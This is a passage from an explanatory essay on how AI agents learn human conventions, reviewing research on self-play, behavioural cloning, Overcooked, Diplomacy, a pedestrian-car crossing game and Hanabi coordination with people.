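where π*ᵢ*(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the player takes action *a* in situation *s*. The reward term is ordinary self-play. The other term is behavioural cloning, and λ sets its weight. A constant λ could in theory create false equilibria, as in the five-player game, and reducing it towards zero during training would prevent this. Lerer and Peysakhovich kept it at 1 in their experiments and found that the agents still learned the group's conventions.

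### Traffic, signals and stags

Lerer and Peysakhovich tested the method in three simulated games. Every partner was an artificial agent that had finished training, so the groups were at or near equilibrium by design. The results do not show how the method would work with people.

In the traffic game, ten agents move around a grid and can see only nearby agents. Each earns 1 for reaching its goal and loses 5 for hitting another agent. Across 20 self-play runs, the agents learned to keep left in some and right in others. An agent that had learned one convention did badly among nine agents that had learned the other. Twenty observations, two for each agent, were enough to guide a new agent to the group's convention. Behavioural cloning on the same 20 observations did not produce a competent driver.

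In the signalling game, a speaker knows which of three landmarks is the goal and can send one of 20 symbols to a listener, who has to move to that landmark. The speaker could use any of the 20 symbols for the first landmark, any of the remaining 19 for the second and any of the remaining 18 for the third. This gives 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 incompatible languages, and more if a landmark can have several symbols.

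Cloning was enough for the speaker, which only has to learn three symbols. If the observations are random and the speaker being copied is consistent, all three symbols will have appeared after five or six observations on average. The cloned listener failed badly. It has to learn both what the symbols mean and how to move to a landmark from anywhere on the map. With fewer than 1,024 observations, its scores were too low to appear on the researchers' graph. A listener trained with self-play as well as observations did well with relatively few observations.

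The third game is a stag hunt on an eight-by-eight grid. An agent earns 1 for stepping on a plant, and both agents earn 5 if they step on the stag at the same moment. None of the 40 runs of ordinary self-play led to joint hunting, because an agent gains nothing by hunting the stag until its partner has learned to hunt it too. To create partners that hunted, the researchers had to change the rewards during their training.

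With a moderate number of observations of these hunters, new agents often learned to hunt under the original rewards. They earned more than pairs trained together by self-play alone. In traffic and signalling, the observations helped the agent choose among conventions that self-play could find by itself, while in hunting they led it to a convention that self-play repeatedly failed to find.

### Why cloning needs more data

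If a learner already knows how to drive on either side of the road, seeing a few cars on the right is enough for it to choose a side. A policy trained only by behavioural cloning needs more data, because it must also learn from that data how to steer, when to brake and what to do after a mistake.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that a clone's actions affect which situations it meets next. A driving clone that drifts slightly towards the kerb may reach a position that never appears in the records, where it is more likely to make another mistake.

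They showed that the clone's extra penalty, compared with the demonstrator's, can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task has *T* steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, and the clone acts differently from the demonstrator in a fraction ε of the situations the demonstrator meets. The clone's total penalty can then exceed the demonstrator's by as much as *T*²ε.

A clone with a 1% error rate can fail at every step of a 100-step task. The worst-case number of mistakes is 100² × 0.01 = 100, rather than the one that might be expected. This can happen if the clone always makes its one mistake at the first step. It would act correctly in the other 99% of the recorded situations, but it never reaches them.

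A less extreme case has the same problem. If a clone has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step and never recovers, it will spend on average about 37 of 100 steps in error. Over 200 steps, the average is about 114, so doubling the length roughly triples the number of steps in error.

Established conventions may make this worse. When everyone drives on the same side, cars rarely meet head-on, so driving records contain little about what to do when that happens.

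Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It works as follows:

1. Train a clone on the demonstrator's records.
2. Let the clone act, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the demonstrator what to do in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the records, train again and repeat.

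The extra cost is then roughly *uT*ε, where *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. This extra cost grows in proportion to the task's length. With 100 steps and a 1% error rate, it is about *u*.

If the demonstrator can correct a mistake within a few steps, *u* is small however long the task is. If a mistake causes lasting damage, *u* can be nearly as large as *T*, and DAgger's guarantee is no better than cloning's. Unlike cloning's error rate, DAgger's covers the situations that the learner reaches, where 1% may be harder to achieve.

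DAgger needs a member of the group who can answer questions, and observationally augmented self-play needs a simulator. In the simulator, agents make mistakes over many thousands of episodes and learn from the rewards how to recover, so the observations only have to identify the convention. The saving in data therefore depends on having a simulator with accurate rules and rewards, which engineers can build for cars on a grid but nobody has for a dinner party.

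Games with several players add another difficulty, because a clone can reproduce what happens at an equilibrium without being part of one. To check that no player could gain by deviating, a learner has to know how the others would respond, and the data may contain no such responses. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (2025), which gives the first analysis of how much data behavioural cloning needs in such games, therefore uses methods that question the experts. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) points out that these methods can need a lot of data. Halving the permitted error multiplies the amount of data by 256 in the theoretical guarantee for one of them, and by four in the guarantee for cloning.

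Recent work on driving suggests that the saving also holds for records of real people. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) rewarded simulated cars for reaching their goals safely, and found that thirty minutes of human driving records were enough to keep the cars' behaviour close to people's. By their count, comparable imitation methods use about 1,250 hours, or 2,500 times as much.

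The cars coordinated with recorded human trajectories that the researchers had kept out of training. This is stronger evidence than a test with artificial partners, but it does not replace a test with live drivers, because a recorded driver cannot react to the new car.

### Actions without situations

Both cloning and observationally augmented self-play require data on the situation in which someone acted. Tucker, Zhou and Shah (2020), in *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions*, argue that this is often hard to record. A full record of an English driver's situation might include the view in the mirror and the driver's mental workload, but a French visitor can notice that the cars stay on the left without knowing any of that.

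Their method adds a large set of the group's actions, recorded without the situations in which they were taken. A second neural network, the adversary, learns to distinguish these actions from the agent's, and the agent learns to choose actions that the adversary misclassifies as the group's. The agent also trains by self-play and on a few observations that include both the situation and the action.

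How much behaviour data narrows down the possible conventions depends on the convention. Suppose a driver faces four equally common situations and can go left or right in each, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible deterministic policies. If the records include the driver's actions but not the situations, only one policy fits a driver who always goes left, but six fit a driver who goes left half the time, and the records cannot distinguish those six.

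Tucker and colleagues found this pattern in their experiments, which again used only artificial partners. In one, a speaker guided another agent to a target by sending it long strings of numbers. The new agents had 4,096 messages without their situations and up to six complete observations, which paired a message with its situation. With no complete observations or only one, they could not tell which message belonged to which situation. With two to four, they did significantly better than agents trained by cloning or by observationally augmented self-play. In all three domains the researchers tested, for some number of complete observations, their method did as well as the others did with twice as many.

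The extra data can also do harm if it misrepresents how often the group takes each action, because the adversary then pushes the agent towards a different convention. With only a single recorded action, it pushes the agent to repeat that action everywhere. Tucker and colleagues saw a milder version of this problem early in their work and corrected it by using more data and giving the adversary less weight. They say it is easy to detect, because the agent fools the adversary but does badly in self-play. They also warn that someone could use a well-trained adversary to pick out and penalise people who don't behave like the majority.

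### Groups that are not in equilibrium

An agent that looks only for equilibria will find one even if the group isn't playing one.

In the stag hunt from the previous section, stag is the better choice only if the other hunter goes for stag more than two thirds of the time. Suppose members of a group go for stag 60% of the time, perhaps because the custom is dying out. The newcomer assumes that the convention is either "hunt stag" or "hunt hare", and that lapses are equally common under both. Since most of the hunters it sees go for stag, it becomes more and more certain that the convention is "hunt stag". It therefore hunts stag and earns 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 on average, when it could have earned 0.6 + 2 = 2.6 by hunting hare.

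A newcomer that estimated only how often people hunt stag would eventually choose hare, but it would need roughly 200 observations to distinguish 60% from two thirds with reasonable confidence. It would learn much faster by assuming that people are at an equilibrium, but if they aren't, it would confidently make the wrong choice.

The same thing happens when a group has more than one convention. Suppose that 60 of a town's 100 households follow one custom for second helpings and 40 follow another. A robot waiter assumes that the whole town has a single custom, from which people deviate 10% of the time. After one clear observation of each household, the majority custom is 20 observations ahead, and the robot calculates odds of 9²⁰ to 1 (more than ten billion billion to one) that it is the town's custom. The robot will still serve 40 households wrongly, and more data of the same kind will only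 increase its confidence. Pooling records from several cultures carries the same risk.

The robot would do better to treat the custom as a fact about each household. It could start with the town's average of 60% as its estimate for a household and update that estimate during the meal.

### Partners who know several conventions

A partner may also be able to follow more than one convention. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) gives the example of two strangers who each speak several languages, some better than others. Neither has a fixed convention for the other to discover, so they try a few languages and settle on one that both can use.

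In a fuller version of the work, Sriraman and colleagues train an agent for such cases in three stages. They first use self-play to produce many agents that each follow one fixed convention, and use a program to group those that work well with the same partners. They then train flexible agents, each of which learns to adapt to only some of the conventions. Finally, they train the last agent with both the fixed and the flexible agents as partners. This agent has no records of the group it will join, so it has to learn about each partner by interacting with it.

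The researchers assume that a new partner is equally likely to follow any of the conventions, just as the newcomer in the driving example gave left and right equal odds. Self-play produces some conventions more often than others, so they also tested an agent whose training gave each convention the same weight. In a game where self-play heavily favoured some conventions, equal weighting raised scores by up to 40% with partners spread evenly across the conventions.

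The final agent learns to test its partner. In a repeated matching game where some matches earn higher rewards than others, it spends three to six rounds trying for a better convention, even if the partner is committed to the worst one. Most other methods adopt the partner's convention within one to three rounds.

This helps when the partner can adapt. In games where the conventions differ in value, Sriraman and colleagues report gains of 10–50% with flexible partners and losses of 0–5% with fixed ones. The largest differences came in a simulated assembly task. When every way of building the object had a different value, the better version of their agent scored 54 with one set of flexible partners, compared with 14 for the best rival agent. Many of the rival pairs got stuck because each agent was waiting for the other to commit.

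How much the agent loses by testing is less certain than the summary figures suggest. In another version of the assembly task, the agent scored 74 with fixed partners, about 9% below the best rival's 81. But in the earlier version of the work, it did better than its rivals even with fixed partners in the matching game where the conventions differed in value.

All the partners were again artificial. The assembly task had five possible end states, and a game in which agents had to meet at a landmark had six landmarks. With so few candidate conventions, an agent could try each in turn, which it could not do with 6,840 languages.

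## Do agents trained on human data coordinate better with people?

Agents trained with a model of human play have usually coordinated better with people than agents trained only with copies of themselves. It is less clear whether the human data causes this improvement, because agents trained with a varied group of artificial partners have sometimes done even better.

### Training with a model of human play

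Much of the evidence comes from a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks share a small kitchen on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and serve it, and each serving earns the pair 20 points. In one kitchen, called Coordination Ring, the cooks walk round a loop. As in the driving game, they can both go clockwise or both go anticlockwise, but they block each other if they choose different directions.

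Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, started from the point that an agent that expects perfect play can only gain from an opponent's mistakes but can lose from a partner's. In their competitive example, the agent expects 3 points and gets 7 because the opponent errs. When the two players share a score, the agent chooses a path that would earn 8 if its partner played perfectly, and gets 1 when the partner makes a mistake.

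The researchers recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each of five kitchens and split the recordings in half. They trained a behavioural clone on one half, then used reinforcement learning to train a new agent with that clone as its partner. They trained a second clone on the other half to stand in for a person in tests. The new agent learned what works with a partner who behaves roughly as people do, rather than learning to copy people. Unlike observationally augmented self-play, this method does not assume that people are playing an equilibrium.

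Agents trained by self-play or in a small population of other agents did very well with their own copies, but when paired with the human proxy they struggled to match even a simple behaviour-cloned agent. The agent trained with the human model did much better with the proxy.

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people online. Each person played in all five kitchens with one type of agent. Overall, the agent trained with the human model scored significantly higher than the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population agent (p < 0.01). It scored higher than both in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. Its advantage was smaller than with the proxy. The researchers suggest that people can learn to adapt to an inflexible partner, which the proxy cannot do.

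In Coordination Ring, the self-play agents usually expected movement in only one direction on any given part of the task, and they kept colliding with people until the person gave way. People had no fixed preference for direction. The agent trained with the human model tended to follow the person's choice when it was carrying onions, but it kept to the shorter path when it was taking a plate to the pot.

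So the people in this kitchen had no shared convention about which way to go, and the agent learned instead that a partner might go either way. An agent could learn that from any sufficiently unpredictable partner, human or not. Carroll and colleagues considered this explanation unlikely, because the population agents should then also have been more robust than the self-play agents, yet both failed in the same way. But the researchers conceded that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance.

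### Training with many artificial partners

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tried to provide that range without recording anyone. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two stages:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, each from a different random starting point. Save each one untrained, half-trained and fully trained.
2. Freeze these 96 partners and train a new agent to do as well as it can with all of them.

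The different starting points produce different conventions, and the saved stages provide different levels of skill. The partners are frozen, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

The researchers tested the Fictitious Co-Play agent in a tomato-soup version of the same game with 114 people in the United States. Each person played 20 one-minute games with a mixture of agents. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soup than teams with an agent trained on a human clone, a difference of 7.8 standard errors. The agent trained on a human clone in turn beat ordinary self-play by 4.5 standard errors, which confirmed Carroll and colleagues' finding.

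People also preferred the new agent as a partner, but the preference over the human-data agent was only just significant (p = 0.047).

The partners' varied skill mattered a great deal. Strouse and colleagues trained another version using only the fully trained partners. They then counted the deliveries that each version made in longer games with artificial partners:

| Test partner | Agent trained with partners of every skill level | Agent trained with fully trained partners only |
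|---|---|---|
| **Human proxy** | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| **Varied self-play agents** | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| **Untrained agents** | 8.6 | 1.0 |

The version without the weaker partners also did much worse with people. People stand still much more often than most self-play agents do, so an agent trained only with fast, expert partners has no experience of someone who stops to think. Much of what an agent learns from a human clone in this game may be how to wait for a slow partner. That would help it work with people anywhere, but it is not knowledge of a particular group's conventions.

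The two agents differed in more than the source of their training data. The human-data agent trained with a single clone, while the other trained with 96 partners. The clone had also learned from a third less data per kitchen than in the earlier study. Strouse and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, and point to evidence that training with several human clones makes an agent more robust. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) combines the two approaches with a method that first learns a model of possible partners from simulated agents, then adjusts that model with a limited amount of human data.

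### Where artificial variety runs out

A population of self-play agents contains only behaviour that the reward encourages. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a person who dislikes onions and wants to cook tomato soup, while the agents have learned that onion soup earns the highest reward. The Fictitious Co-Play agent ignored the person's tomatoes and added onions, which produced mixed soups that matched no order.

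Strouse and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a known and fixed reward, and they expect it to produce poor partners if that reward is a bad match for how people approach the task. Polite refusals are likely to cause this problem. If engineers rewarded simulated hosts and guests for getting food to hungry guests quickly, few of the agents would learn to refuse twice before accepting. An agent trained with them would have little practice with guests who do.

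The number of possible conventions also matters. Coordination Ring has two directions, so 32 separately trained partners will almost certainly include both, unless self-play strongly favours one. The signalling game from the previous section has 6,840 languages, and 32 partners would cover less than 0.5% of them.

Kang and colleagues found signs of this problem even in their four-goal game, which has only 24 arrangements. Agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play scored 987 with copies of themselves but 236 with agents from separate runs. That was still the best result among the five older methods they tested. Their own method did much better, and they report that its agents also coordinate well with people.

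*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes another way to get more variety, called CoMeDi, which deliberately trains each new partner to work well with itself but badly with the earlier ones. The researchers tested four agents with 25 people in Coordination Ring. CoMeDi was the only agent to exceed the 3.25 average of people who played with an expert human partner (p = 0.045).

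The researchers also checked whether CoMeDi had simply found the one convention that people use. Of 5,000 situations from the games with people, 2,349 (47%) clearly matched one of the conventions in its training set, and the matches were spread over several conventions. This supports the view that, in this kitchen, an agent needs to recognise and follow whatever its partner is doing. The *Overcooked* results therefore provide little evidence about settings where nearly everyone follows the same convention and expects newcomers to know it.

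### Staying close to human play in Diplomacy

The board game Diplomacy is a harder test. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map, and everyone moves at once. A player can support another player's units, so alliances matter. In the no-press version, players cannot talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier agent, DORA, that learned a two-player version of the game by self-play, without human data, and became better than any human. In the seven-player game, the same approach produced an agent that played well with copies of itself but poorly with anyone else. Players in the full game have to cooperate as well as compete, and people use only a small fraction of the possible ways to cooperate.

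Their solution is to penalise the agent for departing from human play. They first train a behavioural clone, τ, on records of human games. Each player *i* then tries to maximise

*uᵢ*(π) − λ*ᵢ* *D*(π*ᵢ* ‖ τ*ᵢ*),

where *uᵢ*(π) is the player's expected reward when everyone follows the strategies π, and λ*ᵢ* sets the size of the penalty. The distance *D*, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

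*D*(π*ᵢ* ‖ τ*ᵢ*) = sum over actions *a* of π*ᵢ*(*a*) log[π*ᵢ*(*a*) / τ*ᵢ*(*a*)].

It is zero when the agent acts exactly like the clone, and large when the agent often does something that people almost never do.

The driving game shows why the penalty matters when there are several equilibria. Suppose the records show people keeping right 99% of the time. For a given expected reward *Q*(*a*), the best penalised strategy chooses each action with a probability proportional to τ(*a*) × exp(*Q*(*a*)/λ). Let λ be 0.2, and start training with every simulated driver on the left:

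1. A driver who keeps left expects a reward of 1, and one who keeps right expects 0. The weights are 0.01 × *e*⁵ ≈ 1.48 for left and 0.99 for right, so drivers now keep left 60% of the time.
2. Keeping left is now worth only 0.6, and keeping right is worth 0.4. The weights become 0.20 and 7.3, so drivers keep left less than 3% of the time.
3. After one more step, almost nobody keeps left.

The penalty removed the wrong equilibrium. The trained drivers follow the human convention of keeping to the right, and they follow it more reliably than people do. People in the records strayed onto the left once in 100 trips, but the trained drivers do so less than once in 10,000.

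If the penalty were small (λ = 0.1), drivers who started on the left would stay there more than 99% of the time, because the reward for matching the others would outweigh the penalty. If λ were very large, the drivers would copy the records, including the mistakes.

An easier approach is to start self-play from the human clone and then train as usual. Lerer and Peysakhovich's analysis suggests that a good starting point can be enough in some games. In Diplomacy, Bakhtin and colleagues found that starting from the clone helped, but the agents still drifted away from equilibria that suit human partners. The penalty applies throughout training, so it can counter that drift.

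Bakhtin and colleagues also let λ vary. During planning, the agent assumes that players have a range of λ values, so some stay close to the human records and others pursue reward more freely. The agent then chooses its own moves using a low λ, because the best partner for a person need not behave exactly like another person.

Two versions of the agent Diplodocus played in a tournament of 200 games with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had one artificial player and six people, and all the players were anonymous. The two versions had the highest average scores of all participants who played more than two games. A rating system that accounts for opponents' strength ranked them first and third.

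These results show that an agent can stay close to human conventions and still play extremely well, but not how much of its success came from cooperating, because a strong Diplomacy player also has to outmanoeuvre its rivals. The best evidence that human conventions matter is that DORA succeeded in the two-player game but failed in the seven-player game.

### Road rules inside the simulator

Engineers can test whether human data is necessary by training simulated cars without driving records and seeing whether they follow the rules of the road, but the result is misleading if the simulator already contains those rules. Cars can learn which side to keep to from a map that gives each lane a direction, and what a red light means from a penalty for passing one. In both cases, the convention comes from the people who drew the map and wrote the reward.

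One way to check whether the convention came from the map is to mirror the map, so that the lanes run the other way, and train again. If the cars then keep left, it did. If neither the map nor the reward favours a side, separate training runs should settle on different sides, as in Lerer and Peysakhovich's traffic game.

Maps and traffic laws also rarely specify how large a gap a driver should leave, or who goes first when two people hesitate at once. Records of human driving are more likely to be useful for such decisions. Cornelisse and colleagues found them useful, but only in tests with recorded drivers.

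### Who crosses first?

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, studied one of these unwritten conventions with people who could react. In their computer game, designed at Tsinghua University in Beijing, one player controls a pedestrian and the other a car. Both approach the same crossing on fixed paths and can change only their speed.

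Each player starts with 50 points and loses some for every moment spent speeding up or slowing down. The first to cross gains 50. If they collide, the car's player ends the round on −100 and the pedestrian's on −150. One of them has to give way, and both do better if they settle early which one will.

The researchers recorded 3,456 interactions between 96 people, who did not know whom they were playing in any round. They sorted the interactions by the two players' combined score and looked for features that separated the good ones from the bad. They found three:

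- **Outcome predictability.** In good interactions, it is soon clear who will go first. A neural network trained on the recordings estimates the probability *p* of each outcome (pedestrian first, car first or collision). The uncertainty at any moment is −Σ *p* log₂ *p*. The researchers add this up over the interaction and treat a total above 5.27 as a sign of deadlock.
- **Value alignment.** One player presses ahead while the other gives way. The researchers give each player an angle from 0° (selfish) to 90° (generous), and in good interactions the two angles add up to about 90°.
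- **Advantage awareness.** The player who starts closer or faster tends to go first. When neither has a head start, the car tends to go first.

The researchers then wrote these principles into the instructions for five fairly small language models. They replayed 6,924 moments from the human recordings and let each model take over one of the players for two seconds. With a plain description of the game, three of the models raised the estimated risk of a collision without crossing first more often. A fourth crossed first more often but at greater risk, and GPT-5.4-Mini was safer but crossed first less often. With the principles, three models had a lower collision risk than people and crossed first about as often. The other two also balanced safety against crossing first better than they had with the plain description.

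The language models were too slow to play live. Yang and colleagues therefore trained small neural networks to copy the decisions of one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, under four sets of instructions. A further 24 people played 72 rounds each, 18 with each network. The approximate average scores below follow from the ratios that the researchers report and from the 68 points that people averaged with the norm-guided agent:

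| Who the person played with | Partner's score | Person's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent given the three principles** | 52 | 68 | 120 |
| **Agent told to fear collisions** | 47 | 60 | 107 |
| **Agent told to predict the other player first** | 48 | 32 | 80 |
| **Agent given only the rules** | 21 | 9 | 30 |
| **Another person, in the first experiment** | 42 | 42 | 84 |

The agent with the principles and its human partner together scored 43% more than two people did. The person got most of the gain, earning about 26 points more than people had earned with each other, while the agent earned about 10 more.

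The agent that was only told to avoid collisions also beat human pairs, by about 28%, which is roughly two thirds of the best agent's gain. The scoring helps explain this. A collision gives the pair −250 points, so replacing ten collisions in every 100 rounds with crossings worth 120 would raise the average by 37 points, about the whole difference between human pairs and the best agent. The agent with the principles scored 12% more than the cautious one, but much of the improvement over people may have come from avoiding collisions.

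Human pairs are also a weak benchmark here. The researchers paid the 96 participants by final rank, so a player who let someone else go first gave 50 points to a rival. People paid by joint score might have done better.

### Can imitation recover the norm?

Yang and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from a second comparison. They trained four more networks directly on the human decisions. One learned from all the interactions, and the other three learned only from the better ones, with the most selective using only the highest-scoring group. These four networks then played each other and the four networks copied from the language model, playing 1,000 games for each pairing and assignment of roles.

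None of the imitators did as well as the agent with the principles, and the one trained only on the best interactions did worse than the other three. The researchers conclude that the logic of human coordination "cannot be recovered from trajectory imitation" and that designers have to state the norms explicitly.

The imitator trained on the most strictly selected interactions did poorly, which fits what is known about compounding error. In the best interactions, one player gives way early, so they contain few examples of how to get out of a standoff. The strict selection also left this imitator with the least data. Its failure is a good reason to keep records of awkward encounters, but it doesn't show that imitation cannot work.

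The agent with the principles is also an imitator. The network that played with people learned to reproduce the language model's decisions from only positions, speeds, distances, times and its own role. It never received the written principles, the uncertainty measure or the angles. It had the same design as the networks that copied people, so a small behavioural clone can learn to follow the norm if its demonstrator does so consistently.

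The agents therefore learned from importantly different demonstrators. Those that imitated people copied players who averaged 42 points, and a clone seldom does much better than the people it copies. The agent that imitated the language model learned from decisions that the researchers had already improved with their instructions. It may also have had more examples, because the language model made several decisions after each replayed moment, while the agents that imitated people learned only from the decision at that moment.

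The human imitators never played with people either. Their scores come from games with other artificial agents, including the reckless one given only the rules. An agent that copies ordinary people might score badly with those agents and still be easy for a person to work with. Carroll and colleagues also used their clone as a training partner for an agent that learned from rewards, a method that Yang and colleagues did not test with people.

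In a further experiment, the researchers took a network that had learned from human decisions and trained it further by reinforcement learning, with a mixture of human clones and copies of the language model as partners. When rewarded only for the game's score and related signals, the network earned a fairly high individual score but a notably lower total score. When it also received rewards for following the principles, it had the highest individual and total scores of all ten agents in a larger tournament. Its estimated collision risk was about 5%, compared with 15% for the version without those extra rewards.

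This suggests that the principles are useful outside written instructions. But the second version's reward also included the other player's expected score and doubled the penalty for collision risk. Either change could have raised the total without the three principles. Both versions also started from an imitation of human play, so the experiment is evidence for combining imitation with explicit norms and cannot show that imitation is useless.

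The researchers found the principles by comparing thousands of human interactions, and they took the threshold of 5.27 from the same recordings. Their study compares two ways of using behaviour data. One is to build an imitator that copies everything people did. The other is to work out which features were associated with success and build an agent around those. The second way did better in their tests, but it needed people to choose the score, sort the interactions and interpret the results.

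It is also unclear how much of the finding is a convention. The scoring rule penalizes players for changing speed, so early agreement was bound to go with high scores. The angles also measure less than their name suggests. Each is calculated from the two players' speeds, and adding the angles cancels out the players' average speeds up to that point. The sum is exactly 90° when one player is moving faster than usual by as much as the other is moving slower, after adjusting for the car's greater speed. A designer could have guessed from the payoffs alone that one player should speed up and the other slow down.

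Who gives way is arbitrary when neither player has a head start. In the recordings, the car tended to go first, so the agent was instructed to be more assertive as a car and more cautious as a pedestrian. The car may have gone first because the pedestrian's penalty was larger, or because of habits participants brought from the street. The study cannot separate these explanations because every participant played with the same penalties and the researchers recorded only age and sex. They did not compare people from different countries or cities.

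Two towns could satisfy the first two principles equally well, one by having cars stop for pedestrians and the other by having pedestrians wait for cars. An agent with these instructions would fit in better in the second town. In the first town, a car following them might keep going as a pedestrian stepped out expecting it to stop.

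## What does Hanabi show about conventions that people teach one another?

Researchers also used the card game Hanabi to test Other-Play. The game has a community of players who write down their conventions and teach them to newcomers, so researchers can compare what these players do with what agents work out for themselves.

### How hints acquire extra meanings

Hanabi is a cooperative game for two to five players. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5, and the players try to build a stack of each colour in ascending order. They score one point for each card they place, up to 25. Each player sees everyone's cards except their own. On a turn, a player can play a card, discard one or give a hint that identifies every card of one colour or number in another player's hand. Giving a hint uses one of eight shared tokens, and discarding a card recovers one. After three plays that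 don't fit the stacks, the game ends with a score of zero.

In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) calculate that players can give at most 29 hints in a game. That is too few to tell them both the colour and the number of all 25 cards they need to play, so they also have to draw conclusions from a partner's choice of hint. For example, a player who learns only that one of her cards is red may conclude that she can play it, because her partner would otherwise have had little reason to mention it. Even beginners do this in their first game. Like the signals in Chater's game with bananas and scorpions, this kind of inference needs no shared history.

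Experienced players also use a move called the finesse. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carl play in that order, the white stack has reached 1, and the red stack is empty. Anna tells Carl that one of his cards is a 2. It is the red 2, but Carl will probably take it for the white 2 and play it by mistake. Ben can see Carl's card and concludes that the hint makes sense only if he holds the red 1 and plays it first, so that one hint gets both cards played.

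Bard and colleagues think players could work this out without an established convention. But Ben also needs a rule for telling which of his cards is the red 1. The H-Group, a community of Hanabi players, has one in its online guide. According to the guide's *Summary / Cheat Sheet*, Ben should first look for a match among the cards that hints have already pointed to. If there is none, he should play his other cards from left to right. A different order could work if everyone used it.

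H-Group dates from 2016, and its members agree on their conventions before a game starts. On the website Board Game Arena, the person who sets up a table chooses its convention. In one rival system, a player can give a hint about a card's number to tell their partner to discard a neighbouring card. In *the depth of hanabi*, Chen (2023) recalls that at the summer camp where he first played, a hint meant "play all" the cards it pointed to, and the players already had a rough version of the finesse.

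### Off-belief learning

Self-play agents also give hints extra meanings, but these vary from one training run to the next. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that controls how much an agent infers from a move.

A Hanabi player has to judge what a partner's past moves reveal about the hidden cards and what the partner will do next. In ordinary self-play, agents use the same strategy for both judgements, so a hint can come to mean anything they happen to use it for. Off-belief learning separates them:

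1. Start with a strategy, π₀, that chooses moves at random.
2. Estimate the hidden cards as if π₀ had made every past move. If a random player points to a card and says "green", the card is green, but the choice of hint reveals almost nothing else.
3. Learn the strategy, π₁, that scores best from then on, assuming that everyone else will also follow π₁. This is level 1.
4. For level 2, repeat the process with π₁ in place of π₀, and continue in the same way for higher levels.

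If *h* is what the agent has seen and *w* is a possible arrangement of the cards, the agent values its position at

sum over *w* of *P*(*w* | *h*, π₀) × *V*(*w*, π₁),

where *V*(*w*, π₁) is the expected score from that arrangement when everyone follows π₁. The old strategy supplies the probabilities, and the new one supplies the scores.

Hu and colleagues illustrate level 1 with a small game. Alice knows whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess. The pair gains 10 points if he is right, loses 10 if he is wrong, and gains 0.5 if he declines to guess. Alice can signal with a light without losing points, give up 5 points to let Bob see the pet, or end the game for a gain of 1. Self-play agents use the light as a code and score 10 with their training partners, but agents from separate training runs often have opposite codes and lose 10. At level 1, Bob treats the light as meaningless,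 so Alice gives up 5 points to show him the pet, and any two level 1 agents score 5 together.

At level 2, hints begin to carry more information. Suppose a card is equally likely to be playable or not, and a level 1 partner is three times as likely to hint at the card if it is playable. A level 2 agent that receives the hint puts the odds that the card is playable at three to one.

Hu and colleagues prove that a given π₀ leads to only one π₁ if the amount of randomness in the agent's choices is fixed. Separately trained agents should therefore arrive at the same strategy. But the proof covers only games in which players take turns. In the driving game, where both drivers choose at once, off-belief learning is the same as self-play and can settle on either side. Having the drivers choose in secret one after the other doesn't help much, because the second assumes that the first chose at random,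 so neither side looks better. Off-belief learning works in Hanabi because a hint has a literal meaning to start from, which a choice of lane lacks.

Level 1 agents averaged 20.92 points with copies of themselves and 20.85 with level 1 agents from other runs. Level 4 agents averaged 24.10 and 23.76 in the same pairings. With an agent trained to imitate human players, level 1 agents averaged 13.56 and level 4 agents 16.76, compared with 8.55 for agents trained by Other-Play. So agents that reason from the literal meaning of hints can arrive at some of the meanings people use, or compatible ones.

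### Does a small sample of human games help?

In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) set up a larger test. They collected 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, all played by people using H-Group conventions. They trained behavioural clones on these games, then improved them by reinforcement learning with a penalty for departures from the cloned behaviour, much as Bakhtin and colleagues did for Diplomacy.

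The resulting agents serve as human proxies. When paired with copies of themselves in two-player games, the original clones scored zero in 11–18% of games, while the proxies did so in at most 0.1%. The proxies still predicted 63% of people's moves in games they had not trained on, slightly fewer than the clones did.

The researchers keep the proxies on their own server and have released only 1,858 two-player games and 1,221 three-player games. Other teams can train on these, then test an agent in 1,000 games with the proxies. The first two-player results were:

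| Agent | Human games used | Average score with the proxies |
|---|---|---|
| **Off-belief learning, level 4** | None | 21.04 |
| **Agent trained with a human clone as partner** | 1,858 | 19.41 |
| **Fictitious Co-Play** | None | 14.01 |
| **Other-Play** | None | 13.91 |
| **Clone improved by penalised reinforcement learning** | 1,858 | 12.76 |
| **Ordinary self-play** | None | 10.16 |
| **Behavioural clone** | 1,858 | 2.12 |
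| **Agent trained with a human clone as partner** | Full dataset | 22.59 |

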